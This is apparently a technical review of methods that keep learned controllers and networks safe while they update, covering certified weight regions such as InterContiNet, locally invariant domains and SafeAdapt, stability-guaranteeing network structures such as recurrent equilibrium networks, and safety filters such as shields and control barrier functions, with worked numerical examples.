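The guaranteed accuracy can be far lower than the actual accuracy. With the share set at 5%, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but the network kept its first-task accuracy above 90%.

Some methods without a guarantee also forgot less than InterContiNet. In one test, a network learned handwritten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. InterContiNet averaged 40.7% accuracy, compared with 18.9% for EWC and 49.4% for learning without forgetting. In a CIFAR-10 test where the network was told which task each image came from, InterContiNet scored 72.6%, EWC 67.3% and learning without forgetting 93.0%.

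InterContiNet also can't handle batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales values using running averages. Later data can change those averages, and the weight intervals don't cover that change.

### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat finding the region as a separate problem from training, so their method accepts weights from any source. The region, which they call a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of weight settings that includes the current weights. Every setting in it must have an expected loss of at most δ on the old task. The loss can be any score of bad behaviour, and in their experiments it is 1 minus the accuracy. If the current weights meet the limit, they form a locally invariant domain by themselves, but that domain leaves no room to learn, so the method looks for the largest one.

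For example, suppose the two-weight network's current weights are 1 and 2, and its output at x = 1 must not fall below 1.62. A symmetric box that lets w1 vary by a fraction a and w2 by a fraction b is safe if (1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 0.81. If only w1 can vary, a can be as large as 0.19, but the box has no area because b = 0. The area is largest at a = b = 0.1, which gives the box at the start of this section.

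For a real network, the method adjusts all the widths by gradient steps. The objective rewards volume and subtracts λ times any excess over the loss limit. λ rises while the box breaks the limit and falls when the loss is below the limit. Accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so these steps use the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. A final check computes the worst-case accuracy over the finished box.

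Volume is an imperfect measure of a box's usefulness. If a weight has no effect on the old task, its interval can widen forever and increase the volume, even if changing that weight doesn't help with the new task. In one run, the volume was still growing after 1,000 steps, although the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. The method therefore saves several boxes during the run and certifies each one. During later training, it projects the weights onto the nearest box, or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

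Choosing which weights may move made a large difference. In a digit test, accuracy on the second task averaged only 20% with an ordinary box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used examples from that task to estimate which weights it would need, and fixed 82.5% of the weights at their current values. A fixed weight adds no width of its own to the output range, which leaves more room for the others to move. Accuracy on the second task rose to 73%, though it varied a good deal between runs. Without the examples, the best average was 39%, so the benefit depended heavily on knowing what the network would learn next.

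With several old tasks, the weights have to stay in every task's domain. When the domains are boxes, their overlap is easy to compute. If a weight must stay between 0.9 and 1.1 for one task and between 1.05 and 1.3 for another, it must stay between 1.05 and 1.1 to satisfy both. The overlap contains the latest weights, but it can only shrink as tasks accumulate. A learner that keeps old examples can avoid this shrinking by computing a new box around its latest weights that covers all the old tasks. With a large store of examples, this version beat A-GEM, a replay method, in the hardest of three tests on digits.

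Without stored examples, the method's average accuracy was generally similar to that of EWC and learning without forgetting. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, it was more accurate than the other methods, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than what they achieved without a guarantee. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 15 for EWC.

### Separate data for the certificate

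The accuracy limit should hold for new examples of the old task, but the computation has only a sample of them. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient margin:

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

N is the number of examples, and β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the margin is 0.039, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy on new examples requires a certified accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples and the same β, the margin is 0.012.

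A single margin is enough for the infinitely many settings in a box because each example gets a single score that covers them all. Interval propagation counts an example as correct only if it can show that every setting in the box answers it correctly, so no setting can have an expected accuracy below the expected value of that score. The score can understate the accuracy of every setting. If ten settings each fail on just one example, and each on a different one, the box gets ten failures.

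The margin is valid only if someone fixes the box before looking at the sample. Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate boxes, each with a true accuracy of 90%. On a sample of 1,000 examples, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the best would typically be about 92.4%, and reporting it would overstate that box's accuracy. The risk is much greater with an optimiser that adjusts thousands of widths to fit one sample.

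Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe an evaluation set held out from training, but their pseudocode uses the same dataset to train on a task and to compute its domain. Without a separate sample for the final check, the certificate still proves a minimum accuracy on those examples, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't extend that minimum to new ones.

An engineer can fix this by shaping the box with one sample and certifying it with another. Saving several boxes requires a slightly larger margin if the guarantee is to hold for all of them at once. The digit tests saved ten boxes, one every 20 steps for 200 steps, so β has to be divided by ten, which raises the margin for 1,000 examples from 0.039 to 0.051. Risks also add up across tasks. If each of five guarantees has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five hold may be as low as 75%.

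### SafeAdapt and the list of dangerous states

Anisimov and colleagues apply locally invariant domains to reinforcement learning in SafeAdapt. The method needs no sampling margin because it uses the complete list of dangerous states described in the first section. The policy, which always takes its most probable action, must be safe in every one of these states, not just on average. The starting policy must also meet this requirement, since no safe box can contain an unsafe policy.

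SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions because a yes-or-no test of whether the most probable action is safe has no useful gradient. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), the most probable action must be safe. The safe actions then average more than 1/(1 + M) each, so at least one of them exceeds that value, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + M).

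With three safe moves out of four, the threshold for their total probability is 0.75. If the safe moves total 0.76, the most likely of them has a probability of at least 0.253, which exceeds the unsafe move's 0.24. If they total 0.74, each could have about 0.247, and the policy would take the unsafe move, which has 0.26.

A policy can fall short of the threshold and still be safe. Anisimov and colleagues describe a policy that gives one safe action a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe actions 0.1875 each. The policy takes the safe action, but 0.25 is only half the required 0.5. SafeAdapt also applies the threshold for the largest M to every state, which is stricter than necessary where fewer actions are safe. To compensate, it can sharpen the probabilities before the test, which makes the most likely action more likely. A safe policy then passes more easily, without any change in which action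 it takes.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the policy has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the policy has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. The table gives averages over ten runs after training on the new task.

| Test | Method | Dangerous states handled safely (old task) | Safe runs (old task) | Reward (old task) | Reward (new task) |
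|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | No constraint | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | No constraint | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, EWC handled 94% of the dangerous states safely, but 40% of its runs on the old lake still failed. In Poisoned Apple, the policies trained without a certificate would have made mistakes only in states their runs never reached. SafeAdapt's reward on the old task in Poisoned Apple fell from 1.96 before the update to 0.91 after it, because the certificate covers safety but not performance.

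On a larger lake, with eight squares on each side, SafeAdapt learned the new task less well than EWC, reaching the goal 88% of the time compared with 100%. But it stayed safe on the old task, where only 12% of EWC's runs were safe. The listed settings include only one strength for the EWC penalty, so a better-tuned penalty might preserve more safety, though still without a guarantee.

The certificate covers only the old task. In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes a label for the current task, and the certified list contains only states with the old label. The certificate therefore doesn't prevent the policy from walking into a hole on the new lake, during training or afterwards. Extending it to the new lake would require a list of that lake's dangerous states and a policy that already acts safely in all of them.

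### SCPO and estimated smoothness

Cao and colleagues work with continuous states, which cannot be listed one by one. Their method, SCPO, starts from a trusted backup controller and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero. It tests each policy with rollouts, which are runs in the policy's environment. Each safety condition has a score g and holds if g is zero or less. SCPO can measure g for any weights it tries but has no formula for the slope of g.

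To choose a safe step, SCPO assumes that g changes smoothly. For a step of length Δ in a given direction,

new g ≤ old g + slope · Δ + (ℓ/2) · Δ²

where ℓ limits how quickly the slope can change. Suppose g is −0.1, the slope is 0.3 and ℓ is 2. Any step of up to 0.2 is then safe. But if the true ℓ is 10, a step of 0.2 could raise g to 0.16 and break the condition, and only steps of up to about 0.115 are certain to be safe.

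Cao and colleagues acknowledge that ℓ is difficult to compute exactly for a neural network. SCPO therefore estimates ℓ from its recent trial updates and uses the same trials in place of the missing slopes. It searches for the combination of trial updates that comes closest to the proposed step while satisfying the inequality. The size of this calculation depends on the number of trials and conditions, not the number of weights. SCPO then tests the resulting policy and, if it fails, increases ℓ by a fixed factor and tries again.

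ℓ is only an estimate, so the final test has to rule out bad steps, and it can do so only for the cases it includes. In a curve-fitting experiment, the output had to stay between −1.4 and 1.4 for every input from −3 to 3, but the test checked only 64 evenly spaced inputs. A curve that bends as sharply as the target function could pass the test and still exceed the limit by up to about 0.07 between two of those inputs.

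In a second experiment, SCPO controlled a simple moving object while learning to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The learned policy became more like the expert, but it could still bring the object to rest from the same region as the backup controller could. The expert failed to do so from a substantial part of that region.

SCPO's conditions also address the danger of switching between policies by requiring every policy to reduce the same Lyapunov function at each step. If this condition holds throughout the region, the function keeps falling even when the weights change during a run, which rules out the growth produced by the two alternating policies in the first section. However, a finite set of rollouts cannot show that the condition holds at every state.

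### The size of the certified networks

The networks these methods certify in full are small by current standards. The larger Bayesian networks that Wicker and colleagues tested had close to a million parameters, but only two hidden layers. InterContiNet's intervals covered every layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. SafeAdapt's policies had roughly 5,600 weights in Frozen Lake and 73,000 in Poisoned Apple.

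Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet18, a deeper image network, on the first task, then froze it and computed domains only for the classifier on top.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied the same method to language models, using five of them to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a single linear layer on these embeddings to detect hate speech, certified a domain for that layer, and updated it on five other hate-speech datasets. The domains guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original dataset but slightly lowered accuracy on some of the new ones. The specification concerned the classifier's labels, so the result doesn't limit what a language model might write.

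In principle, the method can compute a domain for every layer of a large model. But a change in an early layer passes through the intervals of all the later ones, so the early layers get very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, the early layers may be almost frozen, leaving mostly the last few free to change.

Freezing the embedding model avoids this problem, but the certificate depends on that model staying the same. If the provider updates it, the classifier receives different numbers for the same text. The old certificate no longer applies, even if the classifier's weights have stayed within their domain.

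## Model structures that meet a bound for every weight setting

Engineers can choose a model's equations so that every weight setting meets the bound. Learning can then change the weights freely. To certify a region instead, they train a network first and then calculate how far its weights can safely move.

A model with one weight is enough to show this:

x(t+1) = 0.95 · tanh(θ) · x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the model's state, u is an input between −1 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The factor multiplying x is therefore at most 0.95 in size. If x is within ±20, the next x is also within ±20, because 0.95 × 20 + 1 = 20. This holds for every θ, even if θ changes at each step.

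Without the 0.95, each θ still gives a stable model, but no single limit on the state holds for every θ. Inputs can push the state to about 202 when θ is 3 and to about 11,000 when θ is 5.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) call this approach a direct parameterization in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*. The learner may set θ to any list of numbers, and a smooth formula turns θ into model weights that meet the condition.

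### Layers that limit sensitivity

Many networks of this kind limit the Lipschitz constant that measures how quickly outputs change with the input, whereas the one discussed earlier measures how quickly they change with the weights. For a matrix, this constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if each layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too.

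Rotations never stretch anything, and a formula called the Cayley transform can produce them from unrestricted numbers. If A = [[0, −a], [a, 0]] for any number a, and I is the identity matrix, then (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) is a rotation. The angle is 90 degrees if a is 1 and nearly 180 degrees if a is 1,000. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, a 2023 paper, gives a more general formula that handles neighbouring layers together and can produce every weight setting that meets the best known practical bound.

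Such a bound can certify a classifier's answer. If a network with a constant of 1 chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, and the output is 0.6, no input change smaller than 0.6 can flip the answer. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) scaled image classifiers of this type to between one and two billion parameters, when most earlier ones had at most 32 million. Their fast update formula lets the matrices drift slightly from exact rotations and reflections, so training still includes projecting each matrix onto the nearest exact one after every pass through the data.

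*LipNeXt* avoids attention, the operation that transformers use to relate tokens, because attention's sensitivity is hard to control. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) rescaled attention, removed the usual normalisation layers and, after every training step, reduced any weight matrix that exceeded a norm limit.

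They also replaced the usual sum of a transformer layer's input and output with a weighted average. With the sum, a layer that copies its input doubles it, and twelve such layers multiply it by 4,096. The average prevents this growth only if each layer's own constant is at most 1. With a norm limit of 16, a block of two matrices can have a constant of about 227, so the model's constant can still grow with each layer. The table shows the results for a 145-million-parameter model, where accuracy is the share of next tokens it predicted correctly in internet text.

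| Norm limit | Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original design) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10^264 is too loose to be useful in practice, but the model seems far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the original design. The norm limit therefore had a useful effect, even though the proof doesn't establish it.

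Smaller networks lost less accuracy. A three-layer transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. They also trained two simple image classifiers to about 45% accuracy. One had a bound of 15.2, while the other, which was trained conventionally, had a bound of 7,619.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues apply direct parameterization to models with memory. Their recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) are contracting, which means that if two copies of a network start in different states and receive the same inputs, the gap between their states after t steps is at most K·αᵗ times the initial gap, with α below 1. The opening model is contracting with K = 1 and α = 0.95.

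A REN is guaranteed to be contracting if a certain matrix built from its weights is positive definite, the matrix version of being a positive number. Instead of checking this after each update, Revay and colleagues start with a free matrix X and compute

H = XᵀX + εI

where ε is a small positive number. H is positive definite whatever X is, and they read the model's weights off from its entries. In the simplest case, with one state and no neurons, H has two rows and two columns, and each step multiplies the state by

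2·h₁₂ / (h₁₁ + h₂₂)

Because H is positive definite, h₁₂² is less than h₁₁·h₂₂, so this ratio lies strictly between −1 and 1. If X is [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and ε is negligible, the ratio is 28/30, or about 0.93. Other choices of X bring it arbitrarily close to 1, so this model has the same weakness that the opening model would have without its 0.95. A variant of the condition fixes the rate of contraction in advance.

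The guarantee holds for any weight setting, provided the weights stay fixed during the run. The distance measure in which the gap shrinks also depends on X, so changing the weights during a run can still cause the kind of growth seen with the two alternating policies.

Revay and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model lost when they limited its sensitivity, using vibration data from an F-16 fighter. When they set no limit, the prediction error was 16.2%. It rose to 17.2% with a limit of 100, 20.1% with a limit of 40 and 30.0% with a limit of 10. Under the limit of 10, a search for the worst inputs found a sensitivity of 8.8, so the limit was close to the model's actual sensitivity.

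The neurons in a general REN feed into one another, so the model has to solve for their values at every step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes that calculation, which makes the model up to ten times faster to train and run, with similar performance.

### Controllers that react only to surprises

Putting a stable network in charge of a stable plant can still produce an unstable closed loop. Suppose the plant is

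x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1)

where u is now the controller's action and w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The controller u = 0.5x is as simple and stable as a controller can be, but it makes the loop multiply x by 1.4 at every step.

The Youla parameterization avoids this by changing what the learned component receives. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) traces it to work on linear systems by Youla and colleagues in 1976. In the version by Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, the controller contains a model of the plant, predicts the next state and responds only to the prediction error:

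surprise(t) = x(t) − 0.9·x(t−1) − u(t−1)

If the model is exact, the surprise equals w(t) whatever the controller did before, so the controller's actions can't feed back into its own input. Any stable component that turns surprises into actions will keep the actions bounded, and because the plant is also stable, x will stay bounded too. With u = 0.5 × surprise, x stays within ±15 once it is there. With u = 50 × surprise, it stays within ±510, which is still stable but may be useless.

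Furieri and colleagues prove that every controller that preserves the plant's stability can be written in this form, so the structure excludes only destabilising ones. An engineer can also stop training at any point and have a stabilising controller. However, Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) note in *MAD* that no known type of network can approximate every stable component while excluding unstable ones. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* that, for linear plants with incomplete measurements, RENs can approximate any controller that is stabilising in the contracting sense.

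For an unstable plant, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, start with a controller that already stabilises the plant and an observer that estimates its state and predicts the next measurement. A REN then adds corrections based on the surprises, which are the differences between the predicted and actual measurements. They compared this design with one in which the REN received the raw measurements. On one task, some of the raw-measurement controllers looked stable over the 100-second training runs but became unstable in longer tests, while the surprise-based controllers stayed stable throughout.

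The kind of stability also matters. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which the plant, the observer and the learned component are all contracting, but the closed loop is not. Under a constant disturbance, its state stays bounded but settles into different patterns depending on where it started.

### When the plant model is wrong

Both designs rely on a model of the plant. Suppose the plant keeps 0.95 of its state at each step, but the controller's model uses 0.9. The surprise is then w(t) + 0.05·x(t−1), so the controller's past actions affect its input again. If u = m × surprise with m positive, the loop is stable only when m is below 1. At m = 2, x grows by about 4.6% per step. With an exact model, even m = 50 was stable.

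Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate give a general limit for such cases:

gain of the learned component < 1 / (gain of the model error × (gain of the plant + 1))

A component's gain is the most it can amplify a signal. In this example, the model error has a gain of 0.05 and the real plant has a gain of 20. The limit is therefore 1/(0.05 × 21), or about 0.95, which is close to the true threshold of 1. The engineer can enforce this limit with a Lipschitz bound on the network, but must know how wrong the model could be.

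Barbara and colleagues used a similar limit to balance a pole on a cart when the pole's mass could range from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Their controller was stable for every mass in that range, while a learned controller without the guarantee became unstable with light poles. When they imposed the guarantee on a controller that used raw measurements, the network had to be much less sensitive and performed far worse.

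*MAD* needs no model if the plant is already stable. It splits each action into a magnitude and a direction, and an unrestricted network sets the direction from the current state. When the plant is unknown, the magnitude fades to zero on a schedule, so the plant eventually settles regardless of the network's output. However, this means the policy can do little to counter a disturbance late in the run.

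### Output layers that enforce limits

For some specifications, it is enough to correct the model's output. The heater's 30-unit power cap, built into the policy as its last step, would hold for any θ. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, generalise this to several limits that depend on the input. For a single limit, requiring a·y ≤ b, their final layer changes the network's output y to

y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

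Suppose the first output must be at least as large as the second, which means a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. If the network produces (3, 5), the layer returns (4, 4), the nearest permitted point. With several limits, the layer moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the limits that the output already satisfies, so the result may not be the nearest permitted point. Min and Azizan prove that the added layer does not reduce what the network can represent, apart from functions that break the limits.

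The formula requires that some output satisfies all the limits and that the limits are independent of one another. *CAffNet* (2026) removes the second requirement. *HardNet++* (2026) handles curved limits by repeated correction, which makes violations as small as desired but not zero.

These layers fall between constraining weights and constraining behaviour. Like a safety filter, they leave θ unrestricted and correct each output. But the correction is part of the policy being trained, so the network can learn to perform well with it. Removing the last layer removes the guarantee, as removing a filter would.

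The correction can also make different gains produce the same output. When the room is 3 degrees too cold, gains of 10 and 50 both produce 30 units of power, so the learner cannot tell from the output which gain is better. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes this as many outputs collapsing onto the boundary, and proposes a layer that maps them into the interior instead.

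Min and Azizan tested *HardNet* on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two obstacles. *HardNet* never broke the safety condition and had an average cost of 519. An unconstrained network and a network trained with a penalty had lower costs, 422 and 480, but both broke the condition. A conventional safety filter never broke it, but had a cost of 948. The filter corrected a controller that had not been trained for the task, so the gap between its cost and *HardNet*'s reflects training as well as where the constraint was placed. *HardNet* and the filter both needed the vehicle's exact equations to turn "avoid the obstacles" into a limit on each action.

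### Stability and goals

Stability does not ensure a good goal, just as a limit on actions did not ensure stability for the heater in the small room. In one of Barbara and colleagues' experiments, the reward favoured small control actions and ignored stability. The best policy under that reward would have done nothing and let the plant become unstable. The Youla structure made this impossible, and training still found a controller that scored better than the original. The guarantee held despite the badly chosen reward because it doesn't depend on the reward. For the same reason, it cannot prevent a controller from steadily pursuing a harmful target, such as keeping a room at a dangerously hot 45 degrees.

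Limits on sensitivity have the same gap. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and a certificate can apply to a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues therefore count only answers that are both correct and certified. A language model's output layer could keep the probability of a particular token below 1%, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole text and its context, and there is no known formula of this kind for harm.

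## Safety filters on a policy's outputs

A safety filter checks each action from outside the policy, so it works however the policy's weights change. But someone has to work out which actions are safe, and checking for immediate harm isn't enough. A filter that did only that would let a car speed towards a cliff until it was too late to brake.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines safety through invariance. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. If every state in the set also satisfies the safety rules, a filter that allows only such actions always has one available.

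### Shields built from a logical specification

A shield works on a finite description of the system. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within these rules, a policy learns to save energy by choosing when to open the valve.

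Software combines the rules and the model of the tank into a game with 602 states. The environment picks any flow the model allows, and the controller picks a valve position. The software discards every state that breaks a rule, then every state in which every available action could lead to a discarded state, and repeats this second step until there are no more to discard. Each remaining state has at least one action that is safe whatever the flow, and the shield permits only safe actions. The valve can't open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow would add 6 litres. It can't close when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 before the valve reopened.

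The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and replace only unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some system that fits the model could go on to break a rule after that action.

The model can be coarse, provided it includes everything the real tank can do. If a new pipe delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room, even though the proof would still be correct for the tank as modelled.

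### A barrier in front of a wall

Robots move through continuous positions and speeds, which no one can list in full. A control barrier function replaces the list with a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h can fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses a quadratic program to enforce conditions of this kind. In a safety filter, that program finds the permitted command closest to the policy's output.

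Take a cart on a track with a wall at x = 1. The command u is the cart's velocity, positive towards the wall, and h = 1 − x is the remaining gap. The gap shrinks at the rate u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ α(1 − x)

With α = 2 and the cart at x = 0.5, the limit is 1, so a command of 0.6 passes unchanged and a command of 3 is reduced to 1. At x = 0.9 the limit is 0.2, and at the wall it is zero. Even if the policy always commands full speed, the gap to the wall shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. The gap is still about 0.07 after one second, and it never reaches zero.

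On an open floor, the filter removes only the excess velocity towards the wall. At x = 0.5, a command of 3 towards the wall and 1 along it becomes 1 in each direction. The projection layers described earlier do the same arithmetic inside the model.

A real controller issues commands at intervals. If the cart at x = 0.5 holds a velocity of 1 for 0.1 seconds, the gap falls to 0.4, but if it holds that velocity for 0.6 seconds, it ends up 0.1 beyond the wall. For a flat wall, the rule stays safe as long as α times the interval is at most 1. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove a version for curved boundaries, with an error that shrinks as the interval does. They say the typical interval in robot simulations is a hundredth of a second or less.

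The cart is an easy case because it can change velocity instantly. A cart with momentum, whose brakes can slow it by at most 1 unit per second every second, is harder. At x = 0.5 and a speed of 1.2, it needs 0.72 units to stop and has only 0.5, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. At the same position and a speed of 1, full braking would stop it just in time. But keeping its speed within 2(1 − x) would require slowing at a rate of 2, twice what the brakes can manage, so the filter's program has no solution even though a safe action exists. With α = 1, the required braking never exceeds 1 between x = 0 and the wall, but the cart has to approach more slowly.

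*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for conflicts between safety rules and actuator limits. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), the main difficulty for nonlinear systems with limited actuators is still finding a valid barrier function.

### Filters that keep a backup plan

A predictive filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. It needs only a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still, and a way to plan a route to them. Before accepting an action, it checks that such a route would still exist afterwards. If it can't find one, it can follow the route it planned at the previous step, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) proposes.

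Suppose the cart with brakes is moving at 0.8, the gap to the wall is 0.5, and the policy requests the same speed for another 0.2 seconds. That would leave a gap of 0.34. The cart needs a distance of 0.32 to stop from 0.8, so the filter accepts the request. At the next check, the same request would leave a gap of only 0.18, so the filter rejects it and brakes. The cart stops 0.02 short of the wall.

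Model predictive shielding is a simple predictive filter that switches between the policy's action and a fixed backup. A full predictive filter searches for the smallest change to the policy's action that still lets the system reach a safe state. This permits more actions, but the filter has to solve a planning problem at every step.

The quality of the backup limits what the policy can do. If the backup braked only half as hard, stopping from 0.8 would take 0.64, and the filter would have intervened at the first check. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* describes this as a structural limitation, because such filters often check whether the backup manoeuvre would work rather than whether the policy's own plan is safe.

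The most permissive filter would use the largest possible invariant set. Reachability analysis can approximate this set on a grid by working backwards from the forbidden states. With 100 grid points per quantity, a grid over position and speed has 10,000 points, but a grid over six quantities has a trillion. Schoellig and colleagues note that a barrier function is usually easier to obtain but covers only part of the set.

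### What the guarantee depends on

All three filters need a model that includes the system's real behaviour. If a draught pushes the velocity-controlled cart towards the wall at 0.1 units per second, the barrier rule with α = 2 lets it settle at 1.05, slightly beyond the wall. A position sensor that reads 0.05 too low has the same effect. An engineer who knows the size of the error can place the barrier at 0.95 instead, though this leaves less usable track.

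Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that a minor deviation from the model can leave a predictive filter with no valid plan. They add a second planning problem with softened limits. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also softens its limit when no strictly safe action is available, permitting a larger violation where its estimate of safety is less certain. This keeps the calculation solvable but makes the limit weakest in the situations the filter predicts least well.

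Some methods, such as SafeAdapt, replace the model with labels for unsafe actions. These labels must account for collisions far enough ahead. If they marked only actions that cause a collision at the next step, every action the cart took at a speed of 1.2 and a gap of 0.5 would count as safe, although the crash was already unavoidable. At least one safe action must also always be available.

The filter must also stay fixed while the policy learns, or learning may weaken the protection. This is difficult when the filter is a neural network. *FAITH* (2026) trains a safety estimate, a backup policy and a filter from stored experience while the main policy is learning. It keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe moments so that further training doesn't erase what the filter learned from them. Such a filter has its own weights, which a bound on the policy's weights doesn't constrain. Engineers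 can at least freeze the filter before deployment and test it as a separate component.

### Violations and reward in filtered training

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't limit how well a policy can perform in the long run, although many researchers have assumed that filters do. A perfect filter uses the largest invariant set, changes every action that could take the system out of it and passes every other action unchanged. The policy can therefore carry out any safe behaviour and no unsafe one, so the best filtered policy gets as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof requires the same filter in training and use, a system whose behaviour doesn't change over time, and a safe starting state. It doesn't cover how quickly the policy will learn.

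They tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter predicted the car's path under the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could reach a known safe state such as a standstill. The other used a neural network to estimate whether each action was safe. They trained five policies per method for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

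The filter that predicted the car's path allowed no violations on either task. The filter that used a neural estimate allowed some, but fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm that ended the run after each violation, neither of which used a filter. Rewards under both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the path-predicting filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent early training driving usefully instead of crashing.

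The experiments favoured the filter because they took place in simulation, where it can predict motion accurately, and because a stationary car is safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup would have to be something like a holding pattern, which is harder to verify.

A filter can considerably reduce the performance of a policy that was trained without it. The policy may keep outputting forbidden actions and the filter may keep overriding them, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that including the filter in training improved performance in simulations and in tests with a small drone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses one filter for both training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

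### Lost learning signals

A filter can hide the differences between commands during training, just as a built-in output layer can. With the velocity-controlled cart at x = 0.5, the filter changes commands of 1.5, 3 and 100 to 1, and they all earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and compare two ways of training under it.

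The first approach treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner has to discover its effects from experience. The second approach treats the filter as the policy's last step and calculates slopes through it. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner multiplies the slope of the reward with respect to the executed action by the slope of the executed action with respect to the proposed one. For the cart, the second slope is 1 when a command passes and 0 when the filter cuts it, so the learner gets no correction when its command is unsafe.

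On the open floor, the action's component along the wall still has a nonzero gradient, so the policy can keep learning about that direction. A filter that switches to a fixed fallback removes this gradient too. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), the executed action then no longer depends on the policy.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both approaches. They also compare the two on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the heating and electricity use of a building. With an algorithm that draws its actions at random and learns only how good each state is, the two approaches produced identical policies. With another that outputs a single action, treating the filter as part of the environment often worked better, and several runs that calculated gradients through the filter failed to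 converge. They suggest that treating the filter as part of the environment benefited from errors in the learned estimates, which can leave a nonzero gradient where the true one is zero.

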